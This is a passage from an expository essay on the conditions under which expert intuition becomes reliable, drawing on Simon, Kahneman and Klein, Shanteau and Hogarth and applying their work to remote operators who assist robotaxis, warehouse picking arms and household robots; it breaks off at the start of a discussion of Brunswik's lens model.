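# When reliable expert intuition can develop, and whether remote robot operators can acquire it

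## Expert intuition and the judgments a remote robot operator makes

Expert intuition is a judgment that comes to mind without deliberate reasoning because the person recognises a pattern learned from experience. A chess master sees a promising move before calculating, and a nurse feels that an infant is ill before she can give a reason. Psychologists have studied such judgments since the 1940s, first in chess players and later in firefighters, nurses, physicians and military officers.

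Remote robot operation is a newer occupation that raises the same questions. Robots that drive, lift or carry on their own still fail or get stuck, so the companies that run them employ remote operators to help when a robot cannot or should not continue alone. An operator who opens a stalled robot's camera view may feel sure at once what is wrong and what to do, with or without the skill to judge it. According to a well-known argument, intuition becomes reliable only where the situation offers valid cues and the person gets enough practice with fast, clear feedback. These conditions are hard for remote operators to meet because the failures they see are rare and varied, and they often do not learn how their decisions turned out.

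### Intuition as recognition

The psychologist and economist Herbert Simon wrote in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992) that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." He illustrated this with a story about a woman in a Singapore street who is telling two friends about a new recipe. When one of them asks how long the dish should stay in the oven, she answers promptly, then remarks that she has no systematic rules for such things, only intuition and experience. Simon thought she had stated the psychological theory of expertise correctly. A cue is anything a person can perceive that bears on what is happening or will happen. A cue in the situation gives the cook access to information stored in her memory, and that information is the answer.

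Recognising a friend works the same way. People know the face at once, yet they cannot describe it accurately enough for someone else to recognise the same person. They are aware of recognising the friend but not of how they do it. This explains why an expert can be right without being able to say how, which is the part of intuition that seems mysterious.

Simon also described a mechanism simple enough to run on a computer. It is built from "productions", rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". For example, the symptoms a doctor notices trigger either a diagnosis or a reminder that another test is needed. A diagnosis then triggers what the doctor knows about the likely course of the disease and its treatment. In this model, the core of expertise resembles an encyclopedia with a very good index, and the cues are the index entries. The encyclopedia has to be large. Kahneman and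 Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) cites an estimate by Simon and his colleague William Chase that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein both accept Simon's definition. Their agreement carries some weight because Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments that showed flaws in intuitive judgment, while Klein had spent much of his studying professionals whose intuitions served them well.

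Analysis can improve on recognition alone. In Simon's example, a chess master playing several weaker opponents at once hardly looks ahead and chooses moves almost entirely by recognising weaknesses in the positions. The master plays only slightly worse this way than in careful tournament play.

### Fire commanders and neonatal nurses

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) extended the idea from chess to firefighting, where wrong decisions can kill people. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, they interviewed 26 American fire officers, who had 23 years of experience on average, about incidents that had tested them. Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then went back over it along a timeline and asked about every decision point, meaning every moment at which the officer could have taken a different course. The 32 incidents yielded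 156 decision points, and the officers estimated that they had settled 132 of these in under a minute.

The researchers had hypothesised that commanders under time pressure would narrow their choice to two options, but the commanders usually had only one. By the researchers' count, the officer recognised the situation as typical of a kind he had met many times, and so knew what to do, at 127 of the 156 decision points. He compared options at 18, and at the remaining 11 he faced something unfamiliar and had to construct a course of action. The officers rarely felt that they had made a decision, and the interviewers sometimes had to supply the alternative themselves, for instance by asking what a foolish novice might have tried.

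The officers rarely drew on memories of a particular earlier fire. The interviewers looked for such cases and found three. In one, a commander saw a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building, remembered another that had collapsed, and moved the crowd back. Otherwise, the officers' memories of many fires had merged into general types.

Klein's group named this process recognition-primed decision making. As Kahneman and Klein describe it, the commander recognises the kind of situation he is in, and a plausible action comes to mind. He then imagines the action being carried out in this particular building and fire. If he sees no flaw, he gives the order. If he sees one, he modifies the plan, or moves on to imagining the next most plausible action if the plan can't easily be modified. He considers options one at a time and stops at the first acceptable one. Each option comes to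 mind automatically, and the commander then tests it deliberately.

The study has limits that matter for any comparison with other jobs. The officers were recalling events, four of them more than five years old, and the researchers relied heavily on inference to classify each decision point. They did not formally check whether two coders would classify the same decision alike. To avoid hearing what they hoped to hear, they first probed for deliberate comparison of options and turned to other descriptions only when they found none. But they were studying how commanders decide and did not set out to measure whether the decisions were correct. The interviews therefore support the claim that experienced commanders work largely by recognition, but do not establish how often recognition gets the answer right.

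Two of the incidents show what happens at the limits of an expert's experience. In one, an officer led his men into a burning house, found what looked like the seat of the fire at the back, and directed water at it. The water did not have the effect he expected. He backed off and tried again, then noticed that the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He did not know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement. The officer attributed his decision to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues offered a plainer explanation, which was that heat, sound and the effect of water fitted a familiar pattern in the fires he knew, but did not fit it in this one.

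The other was a fire at an oil pumping station that took almost a week to contain. The local firefighters had never experienced anything like it, and the commander eventually brought in consultants. People compared options or constructed new ones at 12 of the fire's 22 decision points. They did so at 17 of the 134 decision points in all the other incidents. The contrast fits Simon's account, since people without stored patterns have to reason instead. But it isn't a clean test, because the firefighters at the pumping station had hours for many of their decisions and made them in groups. Klein and colleagues point out that the deliberation may belong to the group more than to any individual.

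The intuitions of neonatal nurses could be checked against blood tests. In a 1993 study summarised by Kahneman and Klein, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter examined nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they did it. The researchers then took them through specific incidents in detail and drew out a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital and used them to build a course for new nurses. The summary includes no count of false alarms, so it shows that the nurses were detecting real signs of infection but not how often they were wrong.

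A few of the nurses' cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A nurse who applied patterns she had learned on adult wards to newborns could have misread those cues while feeling quite confident. Anyone who relies on long experience with people to judge a machine runs the same risk.

### What fallback work consists of

A remote operator's job begins with a fallback request, a call for human help that is sent by the robot or on its behalf when it is stuck, has low confidence in its next action or has failed. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that run autonomous vehicles how their remote staff work. Interiano (2026) replied for Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, and executives of May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox sent letters for their firms.

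At Waymo, which runs the robotaxi service described in most detail, the driving system sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation. Software passes the request to an available agent whom the company has certified for that type of question. The agent looks at the scene, answers, and returns to a pool to wait for a request from another vehicle. In his letter for Waymo, Ryan McNamara wrote that the exchange takes seconds on average, and that the driving system resolves most of its questions before the agent replies. The requests range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles.

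These agents do not watch a vehicle before it calls, so they join in the middle of an event and have to work out from cameras what led up to it. In Klein's study, by contrast, fires took a median of two hours to contain, and a commander made about five significant decisions in each, building up his picture of the fire as he went. Remote operators may also miss much that a person at the scene would notice. The officer in the house with the basement fire relied on heat and an odd silence, whereas Motional's agents have exterior sensors and cameras but no sound from the cabin.

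An operator's options depend on the kind of help the company allows. In remote assistance, a person provides information, approvals or suggested paths while the robot keeps control of its movement. In teleoperation, a person at a distance controls the robot's movement directly. Interiano compares Aurora's specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. The specialists can tell the truck about an unusual road closure, and the truck acts on the suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility's staff also suggest driving choices or approve those the vehicle proposes, and they have no access to steering or brakes.

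Tesla lets its operators do more. They can send single commands, including a short nudge forwards or backwards, a change of destination and a system reboot. As a last resort, they can also drive the car themselves. According to Karen Steakley's letter for Tesla, an operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits the operator to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving, though the company does not regard it as such. A specially trained agent can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, to get it out of a lane on a fast road. McNamara wrote that nobody had used the tool outside training. It is hard to say whether a short nudge counts as driving, but most of the operators' work is easy enough to classify.

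The distinction between remote assistance and remote driving matters because delay affects them differently. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A suggested path that arrives a quarter of a second late usually does little harm, since the vehicle checks it against current conditions, but a person steering remotely has to act on a picture that is already out of date. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that no study or federal standard has set a corresponding figure for remote assistance.

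The vehicle's own checks do not catch every human mistake. All seven companies assured Senator Markey that their systems would disregard dangerous advice. Yet the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that a Waymo vehicle had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. Markey's office treats the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances. That seems fair, because a system that can reject a path into a wall is much less able to reject an operator's answer about a situation it could not resolve itself.

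Fallback work takes three main forms. One is advising robotaxis and driverless trucks, and another is helping with failed picks in warehouses. A picking robot is an arm that lifts single items out of bins, and it stalls when it finds no grip, drops an item or picks up two at once. Typically, a person at a screen then looks at an image of the bin and marks a place to grip, tells the system to skip the item, or calls a colleague on the floor. This is remote assistance, because the arm still plans and makes its own movement. The scene is small and doesn't change while the operator thinks, and a wrong answer more often damages an item or wastes a minute than injures someone. But the objects vary enormously, and the properties that matter (weight, slipperiness, whether a bag will tear) are not always visible in a picture.

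The third form is teleoperation of humanoid and household robots. Such a robot may run on a learned policy, a trained model that turns sensor data and instructions into actions. When the policy cannot complete a task, a person can finish it by controlling the robot's arms and hands through controllers or a headset. The operator then works with one robot for minutes at a time and immediately sees the effect of each movement on the screen. This takes physical skill that answering a query from a robotaxi does not, because the operator has to judge reach, grip and contact through a camera, perhaps with no sense of touch. Homes also vary more than warehouse bins do.

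### Five judgments

Despite these differences, an operator who receives a fallback request has to make some or all of the same five judgments. Distinguishing them is useful because a person can be skilled at one and have no skill at another.

| Judgment | What the operator has to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the scene | What is there, and what is going on | Whether the vehicle ahead is a school bus that has stopped to load children |
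| Predicting what the robot will do next | How the robot will behave if left alone, or after a given answer | Whether a car will take a suggested path at once or wait for an approaching cyclist |
| Diagnosing why it failed | Which cause, in the robot or around it, produced the stop or the error | Whether an arm keeps dropping a bag because its suction cup leaks or because the camera system misjudges clear plastic |
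| Choosing a recovery | Which of the available actions will get the robot safely out of trouble | Whether to approve a car's plan to wait in a blocked pickup lane or to propose two lane changes around it |
| Noticing that a case is unfamiliar | Whether this only looks like a known kind of failure | Whether a household robot frozen at a doorway has its usual trouble with the threshold or is facing something the operator has never seen |

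Ordinary life already trains people to read the scene. Kahneman and Klein stress that this kind of recognition is not confined to professionals, since anyone can hear fatigue in a familiar voice on the phone and a small child can tell a dog from a cat. An adult who has driven for years has met thousands of road works, delivery vans and impatient pedestrians, and most people know from their own kitchens what a wet glass or an overfull drawer looks like. The companies rely on this background when they require operators to hold a driving licence. However, a driver from any country will recognise a bus but may not know what local law requires of other traffic when the bus extends its stop sign. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine licences. Waymo trains them on the road rules of the places they serve, but Markey's office argues that a foreign licence is no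 substitute for an American one.

Operators did not grow up around these robots, so they have to learn to predict what one will do next. McNamara's letter mentions a Waymo car that received a suggested path but delayed taking it because it had detected a cyclist who would shortly be in the way. A human driver might have gone first or waved the cyclist through. An operator learns which response to expect only by watching this particular system respond to many suggestions. A good display can make up for some of the missing experience. Zoox, for example, shows its operators what the driving system detects and what it plans to do. The operator must still judge whether that plan will hold when the scene changes, and in teleoperation must predict how an arm or a wheel will respond to a command after the delay.

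Diagnosing why a robot failed also requires experience with that robot. Three cars may be stopped in the street, one behind a real obstruction, one because its software has misread a shadow, and one because of a fault that a restart would clear. An operator who mistakes one cause for another may choose a command from Tesla's list that won't help, such as a reboot when the lane is blocked or a nudge forward when the program has crashed. A lifetime of watching human drivers may even mislead the operator, much as knowledge of sick adults would mislead a nurse with newborns. People mostly stop in the road for reasons that other people can guess, but a robot can stop for reasons that would never affect a human driver.

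Choosing a recovery draws on the other judgments. Common sense suggests that a car stuck behind a parked van should go around it. In recognition-primed decision making, the expert also imagines the action being carried out. A fire commander imagines what his own crew will do, and he has worked with crews for decades, whereas the operator has to imagine what the robot will do with the suggestion. An operator who predicts the robot badly will accept plans that this mental test should have ruled out, and may feel just as sure of them.

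Kahneman and Klein consider noticing that a case is unfamiliar one of the marks of real expertise. They mention physicians who sense that a patient fits no category they know and begin a deliberate search for the true diagnosis. Waymo reserves collisions and other complex events for a team of its most experienced agents, and Motional keeps supervisors on site and can send staff to the vehicle. These arrangements help with unfamiliar cases only if a person or a rule first identifies them as unusual. The officer who got his men out of the house recognized that something was wrong because he knew from long experience what water does to a fire he can reach. A newcomer would not have known what to expect, and so would have had no reason to be surprised.

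## The argument that intuition needs valid cues, practice and feedback

Long experience does not always produce the kind of skill that saved the fire officer's crew. In the 1950s, Kahneman served in a psychological research unit of the Israel Defense Forces, where he assessed candidates for officer training from field tests and an interview. Kahneman and Klein recount that he felt strongly that he was getting to know each candidate and could predict how well the person would do in training and in combat. Statistics from the training school then showed that the assessments had predicted almost nothing. He remained just as confident about individual candidates after seeing these results, and he called this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

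A good account of intuition has to explain both this interviewer and the fire commander. Kahneman and Klein spent several years looking for one, and concluded that reliable intuition depends greatly on whether the person's surroundings contained reliable cues and gave the person a chance to learn them.

### Two research traditions

Klein belongs to a school called naturalistic decision making, whose members study experienced people at work. The school grew out of research on chess masters and took shape at a 1989 meeting of 30 researchers. Its members tend to admire experts, and they try to identify the cues that experts notice and novices miss so that they can teach those cues to others.

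Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky began the rival tradition, known as heuristics and biases. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and a bias is a systematic error it can produce. In their first study, they asked experienced methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many cases a psychological experiment needed. The experts followed their intuitions and failed to apply rules they certainly knew. Researchers in this tradition therefore approach experts sceptically.

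The two schools also judge professionals by different standards. Naturalistic researchers usually compare them with the best practitioners in the field, often chosen by their colleagues. Researchers who study biases prefer to compare them with a statistical model that makes the best possible use of the same information. A clinician may do better than every novice but worse than the model, so the two schools could disagree about whether she is an expert.

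Kahneman and Klein found that their sharpest remaining differences were emotional. Kahneman enjoys seeing overconfident pseudo-experts proved wrong, while Klein enjoys hearing about bureaucratic procedures that fail. Their practical advice also differs. In a later interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that people should treat a gut feeling as important information and then evaluate it deliberately, but Kahneman wanted them to postpone intuition until they had gathered as much information as possible. Kahneman thought checklists were most useful where cues are weak. Klein was less enthusiastic about using them in ambiguous situations, because someone still has to judge whether a condition on the list is met.

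### The steps of the argument

Kahneman and Klein's reasoning runs as follows:

1. Skilled intuition is recognition, as Simon defined it.
2. Recognition gives reliable answers only if the cues are valid. Cue validity means how strongly and stably a cue is related to the outcome that matters.
3. A person can use a valid cue only after learning what it means. This takes prolonged practice, with feedback that is rapid and unequivocal.
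4. Intuitions also come to people who lack valid cues or have not learned them, and these intuitions can feel just as compelling.

Kahneman and Klein conclude that an intuition formed without valid cues, or without a chance to learn them, can be right only by luck. Nobody can tell from how certain a person feels whether a correct intuition came from skill or luck, so an observer has to examine the environment and the person's history of learning in it.

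A high-validity environment is one in which identifiable cues have stable relationships with later events or with the results of actions. Firefighters work in such an environment, since a building that is about to collapse very probably gives early signs of it. People who pick individual shares do not, because if public information could predict how a share will do, buyers and sellers would already have acted on it and moved the price. The expert need not be able to name the cues, but someone must be able to specify them in principle.

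People who lack the relevant skill often form an intuition by answering an easier question than the one they face. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a graduating university student who read fluently at four. People asked to guess her grade average immediately think of one as impressive as her early reading. But early reading is only weakly related to university grades, so a good guess would be much closer to the average student's. A remote operator who needs to work out why a car has stopped might make the same kind of substitution by asking whether it looks like a car that stopped the day before.

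Luck can look like skill for quite a while. If 64 people each guess the results of six coin tosses, on average one of them will get all six right. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, therefore define expertise by superior performance that the person can reproduce, so a reputation or a few striking successes are not enough.

### Shanteau, Brehmer and Hogarth

Kahneman and Klein did not claim their conclusions were new. In *Competence in experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau had already argued that researchers disagreed about experts partly because they studied different kinds of work. He wrote that decision researchers had mostly studied fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied static fields, such as physics. He thought both groups were right about the experts they had examined. His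 own theory included knowledge, personality, cognitive skills and decision strategies, but he emphasised a fifth component, a task with suitable characteristics.

Shanteau's review of the evidence sorted professions by how well their experienced members performed, as Kahneman and Klein report:

| Performance of experienced members | Professions |
|---|---|
| Real expertise | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
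| Poor performance | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Some of each, depending on the activity | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

He then looked for features of the work that separated the good performers from the poor ones. Expertise was more likely when outcomes were predictable, tasks were repetitive, and people had plenty of experience and good feedback. It also helped if the material stayed still while the expert examined it, and if the judgments were about things rather than behaviour. By these standards, a remote operator whose robot picks items from a warehouse bin has better conditions for becoming an expert than one whose robot travels along a busy street.

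The list does not explain why years of practice can fail to teach people anything. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer argued in 1980 that experience alone is a poor teacher. Larrick and Feiler cite him for the point that unaided learners may focus on the wrong cues and are prone to memory biases. Suppose a robot arm drops a bag that is shiny, half empty and lying at an angle. The operator sees the bag fall but cannot tell from the fall which of these features mattered. If she settles on the shine, she may remember the shiny bags that fell and forget the ones that did not. Larrick and Feiler recommend that learners start with cues that a field has already tested collectively, then practise using them with rapid, clear feedback.

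Experience can also teach people something false. The psychologist Robin Hogarth illustrated this with a story by the medical author Lewis Thomas, which *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells. In the early 20th century, a physician at a New York hospital became known for diagnosing typhoid fever in its early stages. He believed the tongue was highly diagnostic, so he felt each patient's tongue before giving his forecast, and he was always right. His forecasts came true because he did not wash his hands between patients and was infecting them himself.

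The physician had plenty of cases and clear feedback, and his forecasts came true. But he had no skill at reading tongues, and he could never have learned this from his results, because he was causing the outcome he predicted. Practice and prompt feedback are therefore not enough if the person's own actions distort the results.

Hogarth used the word "wicked" for learning environments in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing, and "kind" for those in which it is accurate and plentiful. Hogarth and colleagues later widened the distinction. They compare the setting in which a person learns something with the setting in which the person applies it. In a kind learning environment the two match closely. In a wicked learning environment, what experience teaches does not match the situations where the person uses the lesson. They illustrate the possible matches with a manager who hires people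 on the basis of a test:

| Relation between learning and use | Kind or wicked | The manager's situation |
|---|---|---|
| The two match exactly | Kind | Test scores predict job performance perfectly |
| They match apart from random error | Kind | Test scores predict performance imperfectly |
| Experience leaves out some relevant cases | Wicked | The manager never sees how low scorers would have performed, because nobody hired them |
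| Experience includes cases that no longer occur | Wicked | The best candidates have stopped applying, and the manager has not noticed |
| The two overlap, with a systematic distortion | Wicked | The people hired receive excellent mentors, who raise their performance |
| They have nothing in common | Wicked | The manager judges by physical appearance, which is unrelated to performance |

Random error and systematic distortion need different remedies. A manager with an imperfect test can learn its real value from a larger number of hires, but a manager who never sees rejected candidates at work will not learn what they could have done, however many people she hires. Hogarth and colleagues note that people usually assume by default that the cases they have seen match the ones they must judge, and that even people who know cases are missing have no obvious way to correct for them. Hogarth and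 Soyer (2016) write in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management* that people are typically neither aware nor critical of the conditions in which they learned.

### What the conditions guarantee

Kahneman and Klein argue that skilled intuition requires valid cues and a chance to learn them. They come close to calling these conditions sufficient when they write that skill will eventually develop under them "in individuals of sufficient talent." That qualification matters because even in chess, with its clear results and long records of play, people learn at different rates and reach different peaks, as Howard observes in *Individual differences in expertise development over decades in a complex intellectual domain*. *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, Waters and Gobet's recent restatement of the argument, adds the motivation to keep up long periods of structured practice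 and rejects the view that practice alone is enough.

People can also stop improving while they continue to practise. Larrick and Feiler point out that thousands of hours of city driving do not prepare anyone for professional racing, because ordinary traffic stops challenging the driver. An operator who answers the same easy question for years may likewise get faster at it but improve little otherwise. The argument therefore gives good reason to doubt the intuitions of an operator who had no valid cues or no chance to learn them, but an operator who had both still has to be tested to establish that she is skilled.

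An environment can be uncertain and still have high validity. Kahneman and Klein class poker as a high-validity game, even though good players often lose, because players can learn to identify favourable bets better. A player who repeatedly takes even-money bets with a 60% chance of winning will lose about 40 of every 100 and still finish about 20 stakes ahead. At a balanced roulette wheel, no cue helps to predict where the ball will land, so players can't learn to predict it, even though Waters and Gobet note that they get rapid, accurate feedback after every spin and can practise without limit. Some gamblers still believe they see patterns and bet on them until they run out of money.

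Chance makes skill harder to acquire. A bad poker bet sometimes wins, so a player needs many hands to tell good bets from bad ones. Similarly, when a remote operator suggests a path and it works, she learns little from that one result about whether the suggestion was good.

Waters and Gobet also distinguish the task, whose regularities they treat as given, from the learning environment, which people can improve. This distinction can help a company decide what to fix. More feedback will not help operators identify a cause from a camera image that contains no trace of it. But with robots, the company can also change part of the task. It can supply missing cues by adding a microphone or showing the operator what the robot has detected.

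### Whether the argument is circular

Critics can object that the argument is circular. If the only evidence that an environment has low validity is that nobody has become skilled in it, then the claim that skill does not develop in low-validity environments is true by definition and explains nothing.

Some uses of the argument are open to this charge. Kahneman and Klein discuss research by the political scientist Philip Tetlock, who found that highly educated specialists were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. They take the consistency of this failure as a sign that the problem is in the environment. Collins, in *Expertise*, likewise takes the lack of evidence for skilled stock pickers as a sign that the stock market has low validity.

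However, the definition of validity refers only to relationships between cues and outcomes, so a researcher can look for them in records without asking whether anyone has learned them. Psychologists who study judgment do this with the lens model, which compares the available cues both with people's judgments and with what happened. Accordingly, Waters and Gobet require relationships that humans or algorithms can learn. Sometimes there is also a causal reason to expect valid cues or to doubt that they exist. The reasoning about share prices, for example, does not depend on how well any trader performs.

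If a formula predicts the outcome from the cues in new cases, the cues are valid. A formula's failure is weaker evidence that there are no valid cues, because the analyst may have left out the right one. For example, an analyst who had only the published signs of infection in newborns would have missed some of the cues that the neonatal nurses used.

A lack of outstanding experts is even weaker evidence, because it can have several causes. For decades, baseball scouts and managers judged players badly despite ample opportunity to learn, putting too much weight on appearance and speed. Statistical analysts later found that patience and power in hitting deserved more weight. Valid cues had therefore existed all along, and the scouts' failures did not show that baseball was unpredictable.

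Experts may also show no advantage because everyone is good at the task. Larrick and Feiler report that the front offices of American football teams all assess college players well but cannot consistently outdo one another. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* predicts that experts have the largest advantage over novices on moderately structured problems and the smallest on problems with a great deal of structure or very little. If experienced and new operators read a street equally well, this is probably because both have known streets all their lives.

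The baseball scouts raise a further difficulty for Kahneman and Klein's claim that people will find simple, valid cues if they have enough experience and rapid feedback, except where the feedback misleads them. The scouts' feedback may have been too slow, since a young player's career takes years to unfold. But the argument becomes circular again if its defenders call practice or feedback inadequate only after seeing that people failed to learn. Testing it requires deciding beforehand what counts as a valid cue and as enough practice and feedback. Impressions are a poor guide for setting these criteria, since Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, conclude from the research on expertise that people are not very good at judging who will develop it under what circumstances.

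### Few examples, imagined cases and simple rules

Some categories take little practice to learn. Kahneman and Klein accept that a child can learn to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples. They require only an adequate chance to learn, and how much practice is enough depends on how distinctive the category is and how much the learner already knows. The child has been looking at animals, toys and pictures for years, and adults correct her when she calls a cat a dog. An operator might recognise smoke coming from a robot the first time she sees it, but she may need dozens of confirmed cases to tell a leaking suction cup from a camera error when both make the robot drop a bag.

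It is hard to say in advance which failures are similar enough to count as examples of one kind. *Context Matters in Expert Performance* (Robinson et al., 2022) criticises one established approach to measuring expertise because it lacks a theory of how to evaluate the similarity of problems under real conditions, where context varies greatly. Without such a theory, two people could disagree about whether an operator's record contains one relevant case or fifty.

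Practice can include events that a person has only imagined, studied or simulated. Kahneman and Klein suppose that, over years of thinking and talking about the work, an experienced fire commander has imagined many more fires than he has fought. Peterson, who writes about research on expertise, reports that experts who adapt well to new situations often spend a lot of time imagining possibilities and replaying events. Larrick and Feiler recommend studying rare cases in detail and using simulators, which let pilots make mistakes without the consequences.

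These extra cases are only as reliable as the knowledge behind them. When an operator imagines a robot's response, she also imagines whether her suggestion works, so if she has a false belief about the robot, she will imagine the wrong result. A colleague's account draws on real events, but the colleague chooses which details to mention, and skilled people often cannot name the cues they use. Groups can also pass on mistakes, as doctors did for centuries with bloodletting.

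Hearing about cases may also teach people something different from experiencing them one after another. Hertwig (2018) describes experiments in which people responded differently to well-known probability problems depending on whether they had learned from a description or from experience. Hogarth and colleagues report research by two of them in which people judged such problems quite accurately after seeing simulated outcomes one at a time, although people usually get these problems wrong. Imagined and recounted cases can therefore add to practice, but people need to see real outcomes at some point.

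The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his school raise a different objection. They have shown that simple rules which ignore most of the information can work well in uncertain settings. One such rule is the recognition heuristic, in which a person chooses whichever of two options she has heard of. Someone using it to guess which of two foreign cities is larger will often be right, because large cities get mentioned more, even if she has had no practice in estimating populations and no feedback on her guesses.

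Such rules still depend on valid cues. According to Hogarth and colleagues, the recognition heuristic works when what people have in memory happens to correlate with what they want to predict. A person can use the rule without having learned that correlation through feedback on earlier judgments, and her success is still not a mere accident. Kahneman and Klein themselves say that intuitions from heuristics are often right, though less trustworthy than those based on specific experience. A correct answer can therefore come from a rule that suits the setting, as well as from skill or luck. The reason to trust such an answer is the rule's record, whoever applies it.

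### Unfamiliar cases

Experts can sometimes recognise that a case is unlike any they have met. Kahneman and Klein argue that they do this by detecting a violation of a familiar pattern, so the ability still depends on learned patterns, even though nobody can have practised on a new case. The officer in the burning house, for example, noticed that water was not having its usual effect.

Despite his experience, the officer did not know that the fire was in the basement. Noticing that something is wrong is a different skill from knowing what to do about it, and research on brittle expertise gives reason to doubt that the second skill carries over to new situations. Keestra (2019), in *Drawing on a Sculpted Space*, summarises studies in which experts outperformed novices in relatively common situations but did less well in exceptional ones. *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters* reports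 that novices occasionally outperform experts when circumstances within the field are new. Experts find it hard to hold back a well-practised response, even when it no longer fits the situation.

Kahneman and Klein never fully settled how far to trust experts in such cases. In the McKinsey interview, Kahneman said he would be wary of expert intuition except about things the expert had dealt with often, and would trust it less than Klein does when a problem is unique or nearly so. Klein replied that big corporate decisions have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions, although the environment is not one of high validity. He wanted them to imagine how each option could go wrong before they acted. Their disagreement is partly about how unusual "unique" problems are, since even a one-of-a-kind company takeover may resemble others in ways that matter.

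Kahneman's caution seems right when an operator has never encountered the cause of a robot's failure, at least where a mistake could hurt someone. Klein has the better case on whether experts can notice that something is odd, provided there are signs of it. But some new cases look ordinary. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. If the crew can't see the damage, the fire looks like one they know how to fight. A remote operator could face a similar problem after a software update, if a robot stops in a familiar way for a new reason.

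Operators also have a narrower idea of what is normal than fire officers do. Waymo's agents join a trip only when a car requests help, so they can learn its usual problems but see much less of its ordinary driving. They may miss odd behaviour by the car even if they would notice an odd request.

### Fractionated expertise

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear among both the good and the poor performers in Shanteau's review because they are good at some parts of their jobs and poor at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the norm. An auditor may be skilled with hard data such as accounts receivable but much less skilled at detecting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than they predict hail.

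Experts can develop reliable intuition for one part of a job but not another. Larrick and Feiler point out that a financial analyst can learn to estimate what a share is worth now, because several cues bear on its value and a fairly simple rule accounts for most of it. Predicting how the price will change is nearly impossible, even though the analyst is studying the same company. According to Waters and Gobet, a therapist sees at once how a patient responds to a remark but may never learn whether her long-term forecast about the patient came true. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain General Models of Expertise*, give the example of car mechanics who specialise in diesel engines, transmissions or bodywork.

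For this reason, a list of expert professions can mislead. Shanteau lists accountants among the good performers, yet *Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting* argues that ordinary experience is unlikely to produce expert performance in many public accounting tasks. Both claims can be right if they concern different tasks. *Expertise of Court Judges* (2010) recommends that researchers assess experts on the specific tasks they must perform.

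Skill in one task can make people too confident in another. Kahneman thinks this helps explain the illusion of validity, since professionals get ample support for their short-term judgments and carry that confidence over to long-term ones. The experts Klein has studied seem less prone to this. Weather forecasters and engineers typically decline to judge matters outside their competence, and Klein and Kahneman suggest that clear feedback and direct consequences for error teach them its limits. A remote operator who rarely hears about her mistakes lacks the feedback that would help her learn the limits of her own competence.

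A company will therefore learn little about what an operator can do if it asks only whether she is experienced or how often her sessions end well. If most requests need only a correct reading of the scene, she could have an excellent record without any skill at diagnosis. The company has to ask about cues, practice and feedback separately for each of her five judgments.

Everyday life has already given the operator practice at reading the scene. When she predicts the robot's next action, she can check the prediction within seconds if the video stays on. The cause of a failure may not be visible on her screen, and an engineer may find it only days later, after the operator has moved on to other cases. When she chooses a recovery, she sees what happens after it but never what the alternatives would have done, much as the hiring manager never sees rejected candidates at work. Noticing an unfamiliar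 case may be the hardest of the five skills to learn, because an operator who mistakes a new kind of failure for an old one gets no feedback on the mistake if her response happens to work.

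## Checking whether robot failures give valid cues

A company needs to know whether operators can learn anything from robot failures before it asks how much practice they get. Kahneman and Klein admit that an environment's validity is not always easy to determine. Finding out whether a camera view reveals that a robot arm is about to drop a bag requires comparing records of what operators could see with records of what happened next. Psychologists have analysed judgments this way since the 1950s, and engineers who build failure detectors for robots have recently produced much relevant data.

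### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured a person as looking at the world through a lens made of cues, with the fact the person wants to know on one side and the person's judgment on the other. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) illustrates this with a study of physicians who examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. The features of the slides were the cues. The physicians judged how severe each case was, and the researcher compared their judgments with how long the patients lived.

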